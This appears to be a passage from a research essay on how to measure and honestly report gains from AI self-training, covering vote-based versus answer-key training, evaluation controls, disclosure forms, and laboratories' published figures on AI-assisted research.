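The paper does not report pass@32 for the models trained with ground truth, so it does not show whether ground truth adds new abilities while the model's own verdicts can only sharpen existing ones. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, found sharpening even with a perfect check. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to write small text-editing programs by training on its own programs after an exact interpreter had confirmed that they worked. In all four training runs,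 the trained model solved more tasks than the untrained model with 8 tries but fewer with 64. Strozzi also points to ProRL, a much longer reinforcement-learning run that reported gains at every number of tries, so the amount of training may matter as much as the source.

### Why wrong votes can cost little

Training on majority votes can achieve more than half of the gain from ground truth, even when many of the votes are wrong. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain this by examining how each signal changes the weights. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same prompts, once with an answer key and once with majority votes. Each update combined 256 prompts, and any one prompt contributed less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that prompt. In the first batch, the majority was wrong on 76 prompts, but the combined update still made correct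 answers more likely on 82% of those prompts.

The errors cancel if they are unrelated to one another. If each verdict is wrong with probability ε, independently of the rest, then

average update = (1 − 2ε) × update with correct verdicts.

Flipping 30% of verdicts at random shrinks the update to 40% of its original size but doesn't change its direction. Wilson and colleagues flipped the same share of verdicts, but always chose the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones. These errors all pushed the model the same way, which changed the direction of the update.

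On five models, the average update from voting pointed in the same direction as the one from ground truth, within the precision of the measurement. Training with ground truth still produced more accurate majority answers on new problems, so nearly identical updates at each step can lead to different models. The account predicts a high share of oracle gain on tasks where a model's mistakes are scattered, and a low share where they are not, such as on questions affected by a common misconception.

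### The matched comparison in *Phantom Gains*

Xu and colleagues added a stronger model to the comparison. They trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds on 256 problems per round, using at most one solution per problem. They tested it on 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions, on which the untrained model scored about 18%.

| Author of the solutions | What selected them | Change in accuracy, by training run |
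|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Majority vote | +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer key | +1.8 points (one run) |
| gpt-oss-120b, a stronger model | Answer key | +13.0, +14.7 and +15.8 points |

The bottom two rows differ in who wrote the solutions, because the stronger model's solutions were also filtered with the answer key. The paper nevertheless describes the filter as the only thing that changes. Qwen3-8B gained about 2 points from information about which of its own solutions were right, and at least 13 from learning from the stronger model's correct solutions.

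The share of oracle gain is useless here because the gain from ground truth was only 1.8. Dividing the three voting results by 1.8 gives 183%, −83% and 39%. The gain from ground truth was probably small because the training problems were much easier than the AIME. Qwen3-8B had already found a correct solution to 220 of the 256 problems in the first round, so an answer key could remove few mistakes, and the model could learn little from the remaining solutions.

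A second test gives a clearer comparison between votes and ground truth. It contains 1,163 problems chosen because the untrained model solved them roughly a quarter to three-quarters of the time. Over three training runs, ground truth raised accuracy by 5.6, 5.6 and 6.9 points. Voting changed it by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0, although more than 90% of the votes were right. The averages are 6.0 points for ground truth and 0.1 for voting. A paper that reported only the first run would have claimed a share of 71%. (The second and third runs used 175 of the 1,163 problems for testing.)

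This result looks worse for voting than those of Wilson and colleagues, but the training differed. Xu and colleagues updated the model on eight examples at a time and went through each round's examples three times. Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fail when training returns to the same prompts until their errors accumulate, which may have happened here. Neither study tested this explanation on the other's setup.

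### New abilities in an untrained model

A rise in accuracy does not show whether a model has learned to solve problems it could not solve before. To measure this, researchers commonly sample many answers to each problem from the untrained model, list the problems it never solves, and calculate what share of them the trained model solves at least once. This share is called the *expansion rate*.

Xu and colleagues calculated the expansion rate for a frozen control, an untrained copy evaluated twice in the same way. In the first evaluation, it failed 25 of the 60 AIME problems on all 128 attempts. In the second, it solved 7 of those 25, so its expansion rate was 28% without any training.

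Each of the seven was solved only once in 128 attempts. A model that solves a problem on 0.5% of its attempts has a 53% chance of never solving it in 128, and a 47% chance of solving it at least once in the next 128. Such a problem can easily look unreachable in one evaluation and newly learned in the next. On the same measure, the expansion rate was 32% for the model trained with ground truth and 36%, 17% and 19% for those trained with votes. These rates don't distinguish those four models from the untrained one. The students of the stronger model had rates of 55–67%.

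Requiring two correct answers removes all seven false expansions but doesn't reliably prevent them. Every experiment in the study began by evaluating the same untrained model, which gave the researchers 11 evaluations to compare in 110 ordered pairs. Across these pairs, an average of 5.8% of unreached problems still passed the stricter rule. The rate for the model trained with votes on the AIME questions themselves was 4.8%, slightly below the untrained model's average.

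They replaced the expansion rate with a separate test for each problem. The test combines the 11 evaluations into 1,408 attempts by the untrained model and calculates how likely the trained model's result would be if its success rate had not changed. If the untrained model never solved a problem, one success in the trained model's 128 attempts would happen by chance 8.3% of the time, and two successes only 0.7%. After a correction for testing 60 problems at once, such a problem needed at least two successes to count as improved. When the researchers treated each untrained evaluation in turn as the "trained" model, the test found no improvements in any of the 11.

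On the 22 problems that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts, the test found these improvements:

| Training | Rarely solved problems that improved, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Own solutions, majority vote | 2, 1 and 0 |
| Own solutions, answer key | 2 |
| Stronger model's solutions, answer key | 10, 11 and 8 |
| None | 0 |

The stronger model's larger overall gain does not fully explain this. In a statistical analysis that adjusted for each method's overall improvement, training on the stronger model's solutions raised the odds of solving a rarely solved problem by a further factor of almost seven, compared with training on the model's own correct solutions. For the ten problems that the untrained model never solved, however, the difference could be due to chance. The evidence therefore applies to problems the model found very hard, and does not establish that any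 method enabled it to solve problems it previously could not.

### Problems lost in training

Average accuracy can rise even when a model gets worse at some problems. Training with ground truth raised accuracy on the 1,163 problems by 5.6 points, but Xu and colleagues found that the model then usually failed 106 problems it had usually solved before. It also usually solved 149 that it had usually failed. When trained with votes, the model gained 145 problems and lost 88. A frozen control with the same number of evaluations gained about 10 and lost about 8.

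The frozen control's success rate never moved by more than 23.4 points on any problem, and more than half of the losses were larger than that. In one problem, the model must write 199 in binary and then find the difference between the number of ones and the number of zeros. The untrained model got this right in 104 of 128 attempts, and the model trained with votes got it right in 8. In the example printed in the paper, the trained model still converts the number correctly to 11000111 but counts six ones instead of five.

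The model trained on verified answers lost slightly more problems than the model trained on votes, so most of these losses seem to come from the training itself rather than from wrong votes. The researchers chose problems that the model could only just solve or only just failed, so the counts are much higher than they would be on an ordinary benchmark.

### Better votes during a collapse

In the experiments above, the model learned to imitate solutions that agreed with the majority. Xu and colleagues also used the vote as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes the losing answers less likely instead of discarding them. All three runs collapsed on the AIME, where the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

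In one run, the votes improved while the model was failing, so monitoring only the votes would have missed the problem. After the first round, accuracy on the AIME had risen from 18.3% to 29.5%, but 47% of the answers were already hitting the length limit. When this model voted on the next training problems, its votes were right 85.1% of the time, up from 77.9% in the first round, and its answers agreed with one another more often. After training on those votes, 96% of its AIME answers hit the limit and its accuracy fell to 9.0%.

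In another run, the accuracy of the votes did fall, from 77.0% to 49.8%. A fall is therefore a useful warning, but high accuracy proves little. The warning worked in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), where the labels a model produced directly on one task fell from 87.1% to 54.9% correct over repeated rounds, while labels assembled from smaller steps stayed above 96%. The overall accuracy of rewards can also mislead, as it did with TTRL. In *TRUER* (2026), it was still high in the final stretch of a voting run on MATH-500, yet 82% of the remaining errors were rewards for wrong answers.

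The cause of the collapse is uncertain. *JURY-RL* (2026) points out that GRPO normally divides rewards by their spread, so when nearly all answers agree, the few that differ get very large penalties. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Xu and colleagues subtracted the average reward without dividing by the spread. They did not try other learning rates, so the size of the updates, rather than the vote, may have caused the collapse. The same kind of training did not collapse on an easier set of problems.

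### Seven measurement failures

Several of these results would have reversed without a control. Xu and colleagues list seven such failures, all from their own experiments.

| Weak measurement | False conclusion | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per problem | An untrained model lost 9 problems and learned 6 | 128 answers per problem |
| One success counts as a new ability | Voting opened up 14% of unreached problems | The same measure on a frozen control |
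| A fixed length limit | Copying the stronger model did the most damage | The share of unfinished answers |
| Too few problems | Voting and ground truth do equal damage | A calculation showing that the pilot needed about ten times as many changed problems |
| One training run | Voting does less damage than ground truth | Two more runs |
| Ten prompts to test refusals | Self-training made the model 10 points less likely to refuse harmful requests | Fifty prompts, three times |
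| One comparison of untrained models | Requiring two successes removes every false expansion | 110 comparisons |

A student can copy its teacher's style as well as its knowledge, so the length limit matters most when identifying the source of a gain. After one round on the stronger model's solutions, the share of unfinished answers to the 1,163 problems rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. By the end, overall accuracy was slightly below its starting point, but accuracy among finished answers had risen from 65.6% to 84.5%. This rise probably overstates the student's improvement, since answers that fit within the limit tend to be for easier problems.

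The study's evidence is narrow. All training used one model, Qwen3-8B, for about 270 update steps, and the conclusions about new abilities rest on 22 hard problems. The ground-truth version ran only once on the AIME. Longer training, or a method that writes harder problems as the model improves, could give different results. Qi and colleagues tested two model families, but their comparison with ground truth covers only one kind of puzzle.

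### From result to likely source

The table below combines these experiments with the controls from earlier sections. The rows about chance come first because an auditor has to rule out chance before interpreting the other rows.

| Result | Likely source of the gain | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen control changes by as much | Chance in the evaluation | More answers per problem and more frozen evaluations |
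| The gain changes sign between training runs | Chance in training | More runs of every version |
| The score moves with the share of unfinished answers | Answer length or format | A higher length limit |
| Random or shuffled verdicts give the same gain | Format, memorised answers or extra practice | Newer test problems and a second model family |
| Ground truth helps and the model's own verdicts do not | The answer key | Whether the model accepts right answers more often than wrong ones |
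| The model's own verdicts give most of the oracle gain, and random verdicts do not | The model's own judgement | Whether data, rounds and procedure match in both versions |
| Only a stronger model's solutions help much | The stronger model | Whether the training problems were too easy for an answer key to matter |
| Pass@1 rises and pass@k stays flat at large k | Abilities the starting model already had, whatever supplied the verdicts | The same measure for the version with ground truth |

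## What a paper or laboratory should report

An outside auditor may need several training runs to find the source of a gain, while the researchers who built the method could often name it in a few lines. Existing reporting standards cover parts of that information, but none includes a full signal inventory.

### Three standards compared

Kamoi and colleagues wrote a checklist for research on revising answers at test time. It starts by asking authors which of three questions they are testing:

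- Can a model correct its best first answers by itself?
- Can it correct them with outside information?
- Are the final answers better than those from other methods?

For every question, the checklist bars the use of oracle information and requires authors who fine-tuned a model to report the number of annotations and the amount of compute used. Claims about correcting a first answer also require a strong first prompt. Only the third question requires a comparison with strong baselines that use similar compute. An author who claims only that revision improved the first answer can therefore satisfy the checklist without running a majority vote, and many readers will still credit the gain to self-criticism.

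The checklist also covers negative results, which is unusual. It requires researchers who report that a model cannot correct itself to use strong critique prompts and to disclose any tools they withheld that a real user would have. Auditors who remove an answer key and report that the gain disappeared should meet the same requirements.

Xu and colleagues recommend seven practices, all about measurement. Researchers should compute every statistic for an untrained control as well and report an interval for it, give the control as many checkpoints as the trained model, and estimate success rates from many samples. They should also test each problem against pooled evaluations of the untrained model, record answer lengths at every checkpoint, calculate the necessary sample size in advance, and train at least three times. A paper could follow all seven and never mention that an answer key selected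 its training data. Xu and colleagues do address the source of supervision in an experiment comparing votes, ground truth and a stronger teacher, but they don't include such a comparison among the seven practices.

Older work addresses *leakage*, in which a model or its developers get information during development that they would not have in real use. In 2023, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan sorted leakage into eight types, including duplicates shared by the training and test data, and inputs that would not exist when the prediction is made. They and other researchers later published REFORMS, a 32-item checklist for science that uses machine learning. By their definition, oracle stopping is clearly leakage. But labelled training data is legitimate in ordinary machine learning, so a reviewer following this guidance would have no reason to question STaR's answer key.

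| Hidden source of a gain | Kamoi and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Leakage guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key ends a revision loop | Prohibited | Not covered | Covered |
| Critique prompt adds requirements | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Revision uses more computation | Only for claims to beat other methods | Not covered | Not covered |
| Answer key filters training data | Number of annotations | Not covered | Treated as legitimate |
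| Stronger model gives feedback | Counts as oracle information during revision | Not covered | Not covered |
| Test scores choose the checkpoint | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Starting model memorised the test | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Chance, or unfinished answers | Not covered | Covered | Chance only |

An author could combine the three and report the number of grades without disclosing that a stronger model graded the training data. This omission matters a lot for self-improvement claims.

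### A one-page disclosure

The form below records the missing information as a signal inventory and a few counts. The right-hand column gives the entries for the earlier constructed example, in which model M learned from its own solutions to 256 textbook problems. In this example, the researchers trained M once and ran no controls.

| Item | Entry for model M |
|---|---|
| Claim | Accuracy rose from 40% to 52% after M trained on its own solutions, which a script had checked against 256 known answers |
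| Signal inventory | Attached, with one row for each point from seed data to scoring |
| Labels used in training | 256 answers, giving 2,048 verdicts; four worked solutions in the prompt |
| Labels used in tuning | None |
| Labels used in selection | 500 test answers, used to choose one of five checkpoints |
| Author of the training text | M |
| Outside models used as judges or teachers | None |
| What a user needs | The trained model only |
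| Controls | No frozen control, no shuffled verdicts, no majority-vote version |
| Training runs | One |
| Age of the test problems | Older than M, so M may have memorised some |
| Records released | Correct answers and samples per problem, for every checkpoint |

The form separates what wrote the training text from what selected it because even careful researchers conflate the two. Xu and colleagues did so when they described their comparison with a stronger model.

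Readers can also use counts to judge whether anyone could repeat the method with a better model. Kamoi and colleagues found that many methods that fine-tune a model to give feedback used more than 100,000 examples. One of them, SelFee, used 178,000 pieces of feedback from ChatGPT. Kamoi and colleagues point out that developers of a state-of-the-art model would need people to write that feedback. Readers can see this limit if a paper reports "178,000 examples from a stronger model" instead of "synthetic data".

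Xu and colleagues set a practical example of which records to publish. For every problem at every checkpoint, they published the number of samples, correct answers, unfinished answers and tokens, with code that recalculates each figure in the paper. The full text of the answers is about 15 GB, so they share it on request. Readers would need it only to regrade the answers with a different checker.

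### A scale of wordings

The next table pairs each kind of claim with the evidence it needs, running roughly from the most outside help to the least.

| Wording | What the method uses | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Improves with an answer key" | Known answers to the questions it is working on | Random guesses or repeated sampling with the same key |
| "Improves with feedback from a tool" | An executor, simulator or proof checker | The tool's error rates, and who wrote the tests or rules |
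| "Learns from a stronger model" | Another model's answers or verdicts | Direct fine-tuning on that model's answers, scored by an unrelated judge |
| "Learns from known answers, then works without them" | An answer key in training | New questions without a key, and a training run with shuffled verdicts |
| "Learns from written principles" | Rules that people wrote | First attempts by a model that has the same rules in its prompt |
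| "Learns without labels, with labels used for selection" | Labels that choose a setting or checkpoint | The number of labels, and the average over all versions tried |
| "Improves in a closed loop" | A starting model and unlabelled prompts | No change when the answers are replaced, a larger gain than random rewards give, a frozen control, three training runs and test problems newer than the model |

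Many methods use several sources of supervision, and a claim is accurate only if it includes all of them. A loop that trains on majority votes and picks its checkpoint by accuracy on a labeled validation set belongs in the second-to-last row, even if the labels contributed little. If the researchers think the labels made no difference, they can rerun the method with a fixed stopping point and move it to the last row.

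The scale does not measure how useful a method is or how large its gain is. A coding agent that improves with compiler feedback may be far more useful to a programmer than a closed loop that adds two points on school mathematics, and a method can qualify for the last wording with a very small improvement.

Six methods from earlier sections would get these entries:

| Method | Main outside signal | Needed in use? | Accurate wording |
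|---|---|---|---|
| RCI, reasoning tests | The known answer to every question | Yes | Improves with an answer key |
| STaR, CommonsenseQA | 9,741 known answers, as a filter and as hints | No | Learns from known answers, then works without them |
| Constitutional AI | 32 principles and 135,296 human helpfulness labels | No | Learns from written principles and human helpfulness labels |
| Self-Rewarding Language Models | 3,200 human examples, human rankings, and Claude 2 for checkpoints | No | Learns from its own verdicts after learning to judge from people |
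| Absolute Zero | Python's outputs and verdicts | No | Learns from tasks that it set and Python checked |
| TTRL | None in the training loop | No | Improves in a closed loop on the questions it practised |

TTRL's wording assumes that nobody tuned it on test scores, and for Qwen2.5 models on older benchmarks it should also mention possible memorisation.

### What laboratories said about building their successors

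In September and October 2026, the largest claims about self-improvement came from companies describing their own research. The usual term is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems improve themselves and build their successors. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some companies count any AI feedback on model improvement, while others count only AI that does the work fully autonomously.

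By the loose definition, recursive self-improvement began years ago, when developers first used a model to write code for the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the strict definition, which requires a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says the company has not reached that point.

The scale of wordings describes only where information about correctness comes from, while laboratories mostly describe who does the work. A company could hand all of its research to AI agents and still rely on answer keys, test suites and human preferences at every step. That would not be a closed loop, but it would be much more significant than most closed loops. A laboratory should therefore also report what share of the work AI did, who directed the work, and who judged the results.

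In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

On the share of work done by agents, OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, or about 76% of the combined hours. This measures running time, so an agent that spends all night on a failed approach also raises the figure. OpenAI also reported a record number of experiments per researcher who ran experiments, and noted that its computing capacity had grown as well.

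People set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, counting only tasks for which the classifier could find a ground-truth outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. Research whose value is hard to judge may well be overrepresented among the uncertain cases that OpenAI left out. People had also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These interventions are a supervision signal, because people can use them to tell an agent that it has gone wrong. An accurate wording would be "agents completed well-defined tasks that people chose, often with human corrections,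 and a model judged their success". OpenAI's own description is close to this, since it emphasizes human direction.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company allocates computing power. The figure that drew attention was 26%, the share of Anthropic's model research and development that Claude led. As ABC News explains, "led" means that Claude could complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervised it. So people still wrote the prompts. An auditor would next want to know who accepted the finished work and by what standard, which the percentage alone does not show.

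Comparing the 26% with OpenAI's 76% doesn't show that OpenAI had automated three times as much, because one figure counts the tasks that a model led and the other counts hours of running time.

Both companies at least published numbers with definitions. Elon Musk gave no figure when he said in March that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop" in improving xAI's Grok models, a remark also reported by ABC News.

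METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since examined Anthropic's progress by analysing about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewing staff. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that help from AI accounted for much of the change. METR accepts no payment for this work, although AI companies give it model access and tokens.

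This estimate is better evidence of self-improvement than hours or lines of code, because it measures what the resulting models can do and comes from someone other than the developer. But it covers the tasks where success is easiest to define, which are also the tasks where training loops work best, so it may be poor evidence of how fast models are improving at choosing research directions.

### Cost

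Even a small group may be able to afford all these controls. The seven extra checks in the study by Xu and colleagues cost about $400 in total, including $282 to repeat the training. Three of them cost nothing because they only required reanalysing existing results.

Those prices are for brief training of an 8-billion-parameter model, and even there the free checks depend on having enough evaluations of the untrained model. Xu and colleagues estimated how often the untrained model appears to gain a new ability. With four evaluations, their estimate ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, even when two successes were required. It took nine evaluations for the estimate to settle within two percentage points of its final value. A study with two or three versions of a method would have to pay for more evaluations of the untrained model.

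A laboratory is unlikely to train a frontier model three times for an audit, but it can run the controls on a smaller model and say that it did so. It may also list a control as "not run", so that readers can decide how much to discount the claim. The inventory and the label counts require no training.

### Disputed boundaries

People will keep disagreeing about whether a Python executor is outside help or whether a written constitution is supervision, but the form doesn't require them to settle this. If an author writes "Python checked every answer", readers can apply whichever definition they prefer. The disagreement is a problem only when an author labels the method without naming the source of the signal.

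Laboratories' figures are harder to rescue this way, because it can be unclear what they measure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes what Anthropic meant by a "productivity uplift" from one of its models. Anthropic had estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, which would be about fortyfold if the observed uplift is fourfold.

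The Redwood post guesses that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast, and says another forecasting model implies a figure of around eight. The two sides are probably measuring different things, because the gap between five and forty is too wide to be a simple disagreement about research. An employee can, for example, produce four times as much code without finishing a project four times sooner. A laboratory that reports an uplift should therefore state the task, the comparison and the method of measurement. It could write, for example, "Employees estimated that they would need four times as long without the model," which others can examine.

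### Secrecy

Companies have commercial reasons to hide training methods, and also argue that publishing them could speed up competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much an outside assessor can report despite this secrecy. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR still published its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

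Under that arrangement, readers know that an independent group saw the evidence, but they can't check the reasoning. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reader might have reached a different conclusion.

Giving outside reviewers access can still change the conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

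Secrecy is also partly a choice. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and said that laboratories rarely share such data. Pretraining loss is a poor substitute for a signal inventory, though, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which uses rewards from answer keys, executors and judges.

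A company could publish much of its inventory and reveal little to competitors. For example, the entry "Test suites written by people, about 100,000 tasks" would show the public that the model did not teach itself to program, but would give a competitor almost no help in building such tests. A company that considers even the count sensitive could give a range.

### Box-ticking

Authors can complete a checklist without changing anything about their work. A statement such as "We used sufficiently strong first prompts" is hard to contradict. The checklist should therefore ask for the prompts themselves, the number of labels and the number of runs, which reviewers can compare with the code.

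Even a complete disclosure can prove little. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey as part of its evidence about automated research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the survey results provided little information about overall risk. The reviewers criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited earlier research in which people struggled to give calibrated answers to similar surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring. Someone has to review the disclosed entries critically, and that person needs access to the underlying data to check a laboratory's claims.

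### What conferences and system cards require

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, makes authors attach a checklist to every paper. In the 2025 version, authors state whether their claims match the results, whether the paper gives the data splits and explains how they chose their settings, and whether it reports error bars. Authors who answer honestly about their settings would reveal any labels they used for tuning. But no question covers what judged the training data or whether a revision loop used the correct answers. Authors can also generally answer "no" if they explain why.

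Reproducibility statements have a similar gap. The one in *Phantom Gains* points readers to the settings needed to repeat the experiment: the sampling temperature, length limits, learning rate and number of training examples per round. Readers have to go to the methods section to find out which training examples were selected with an answer key.

Laboratories face even fewer demands. *System cards*, the documents that developers publish about a new model's tests and risks, largely follow each company's own format, and no common standard requires them to include a signal inventory. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". OpenAI says that it and other companies should be required to track their progress towards recursive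 self-improvement publicly, and that it will continue to publish even without such a rule.

Anthropic plans to go further by embedding evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics. If those metrics included who or what had judged the AI's work, the evaluators could check that information, which the 26% figure does not include.

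Conferences could act sooner, because reviewers already read the methods and often have the code. Adding one question to the checklist would cover most of the cases in the table of hidden sources: "What information about correct or better outputs did the method use in prompts, training, tuning, selection and stopping, and where did it come from?"
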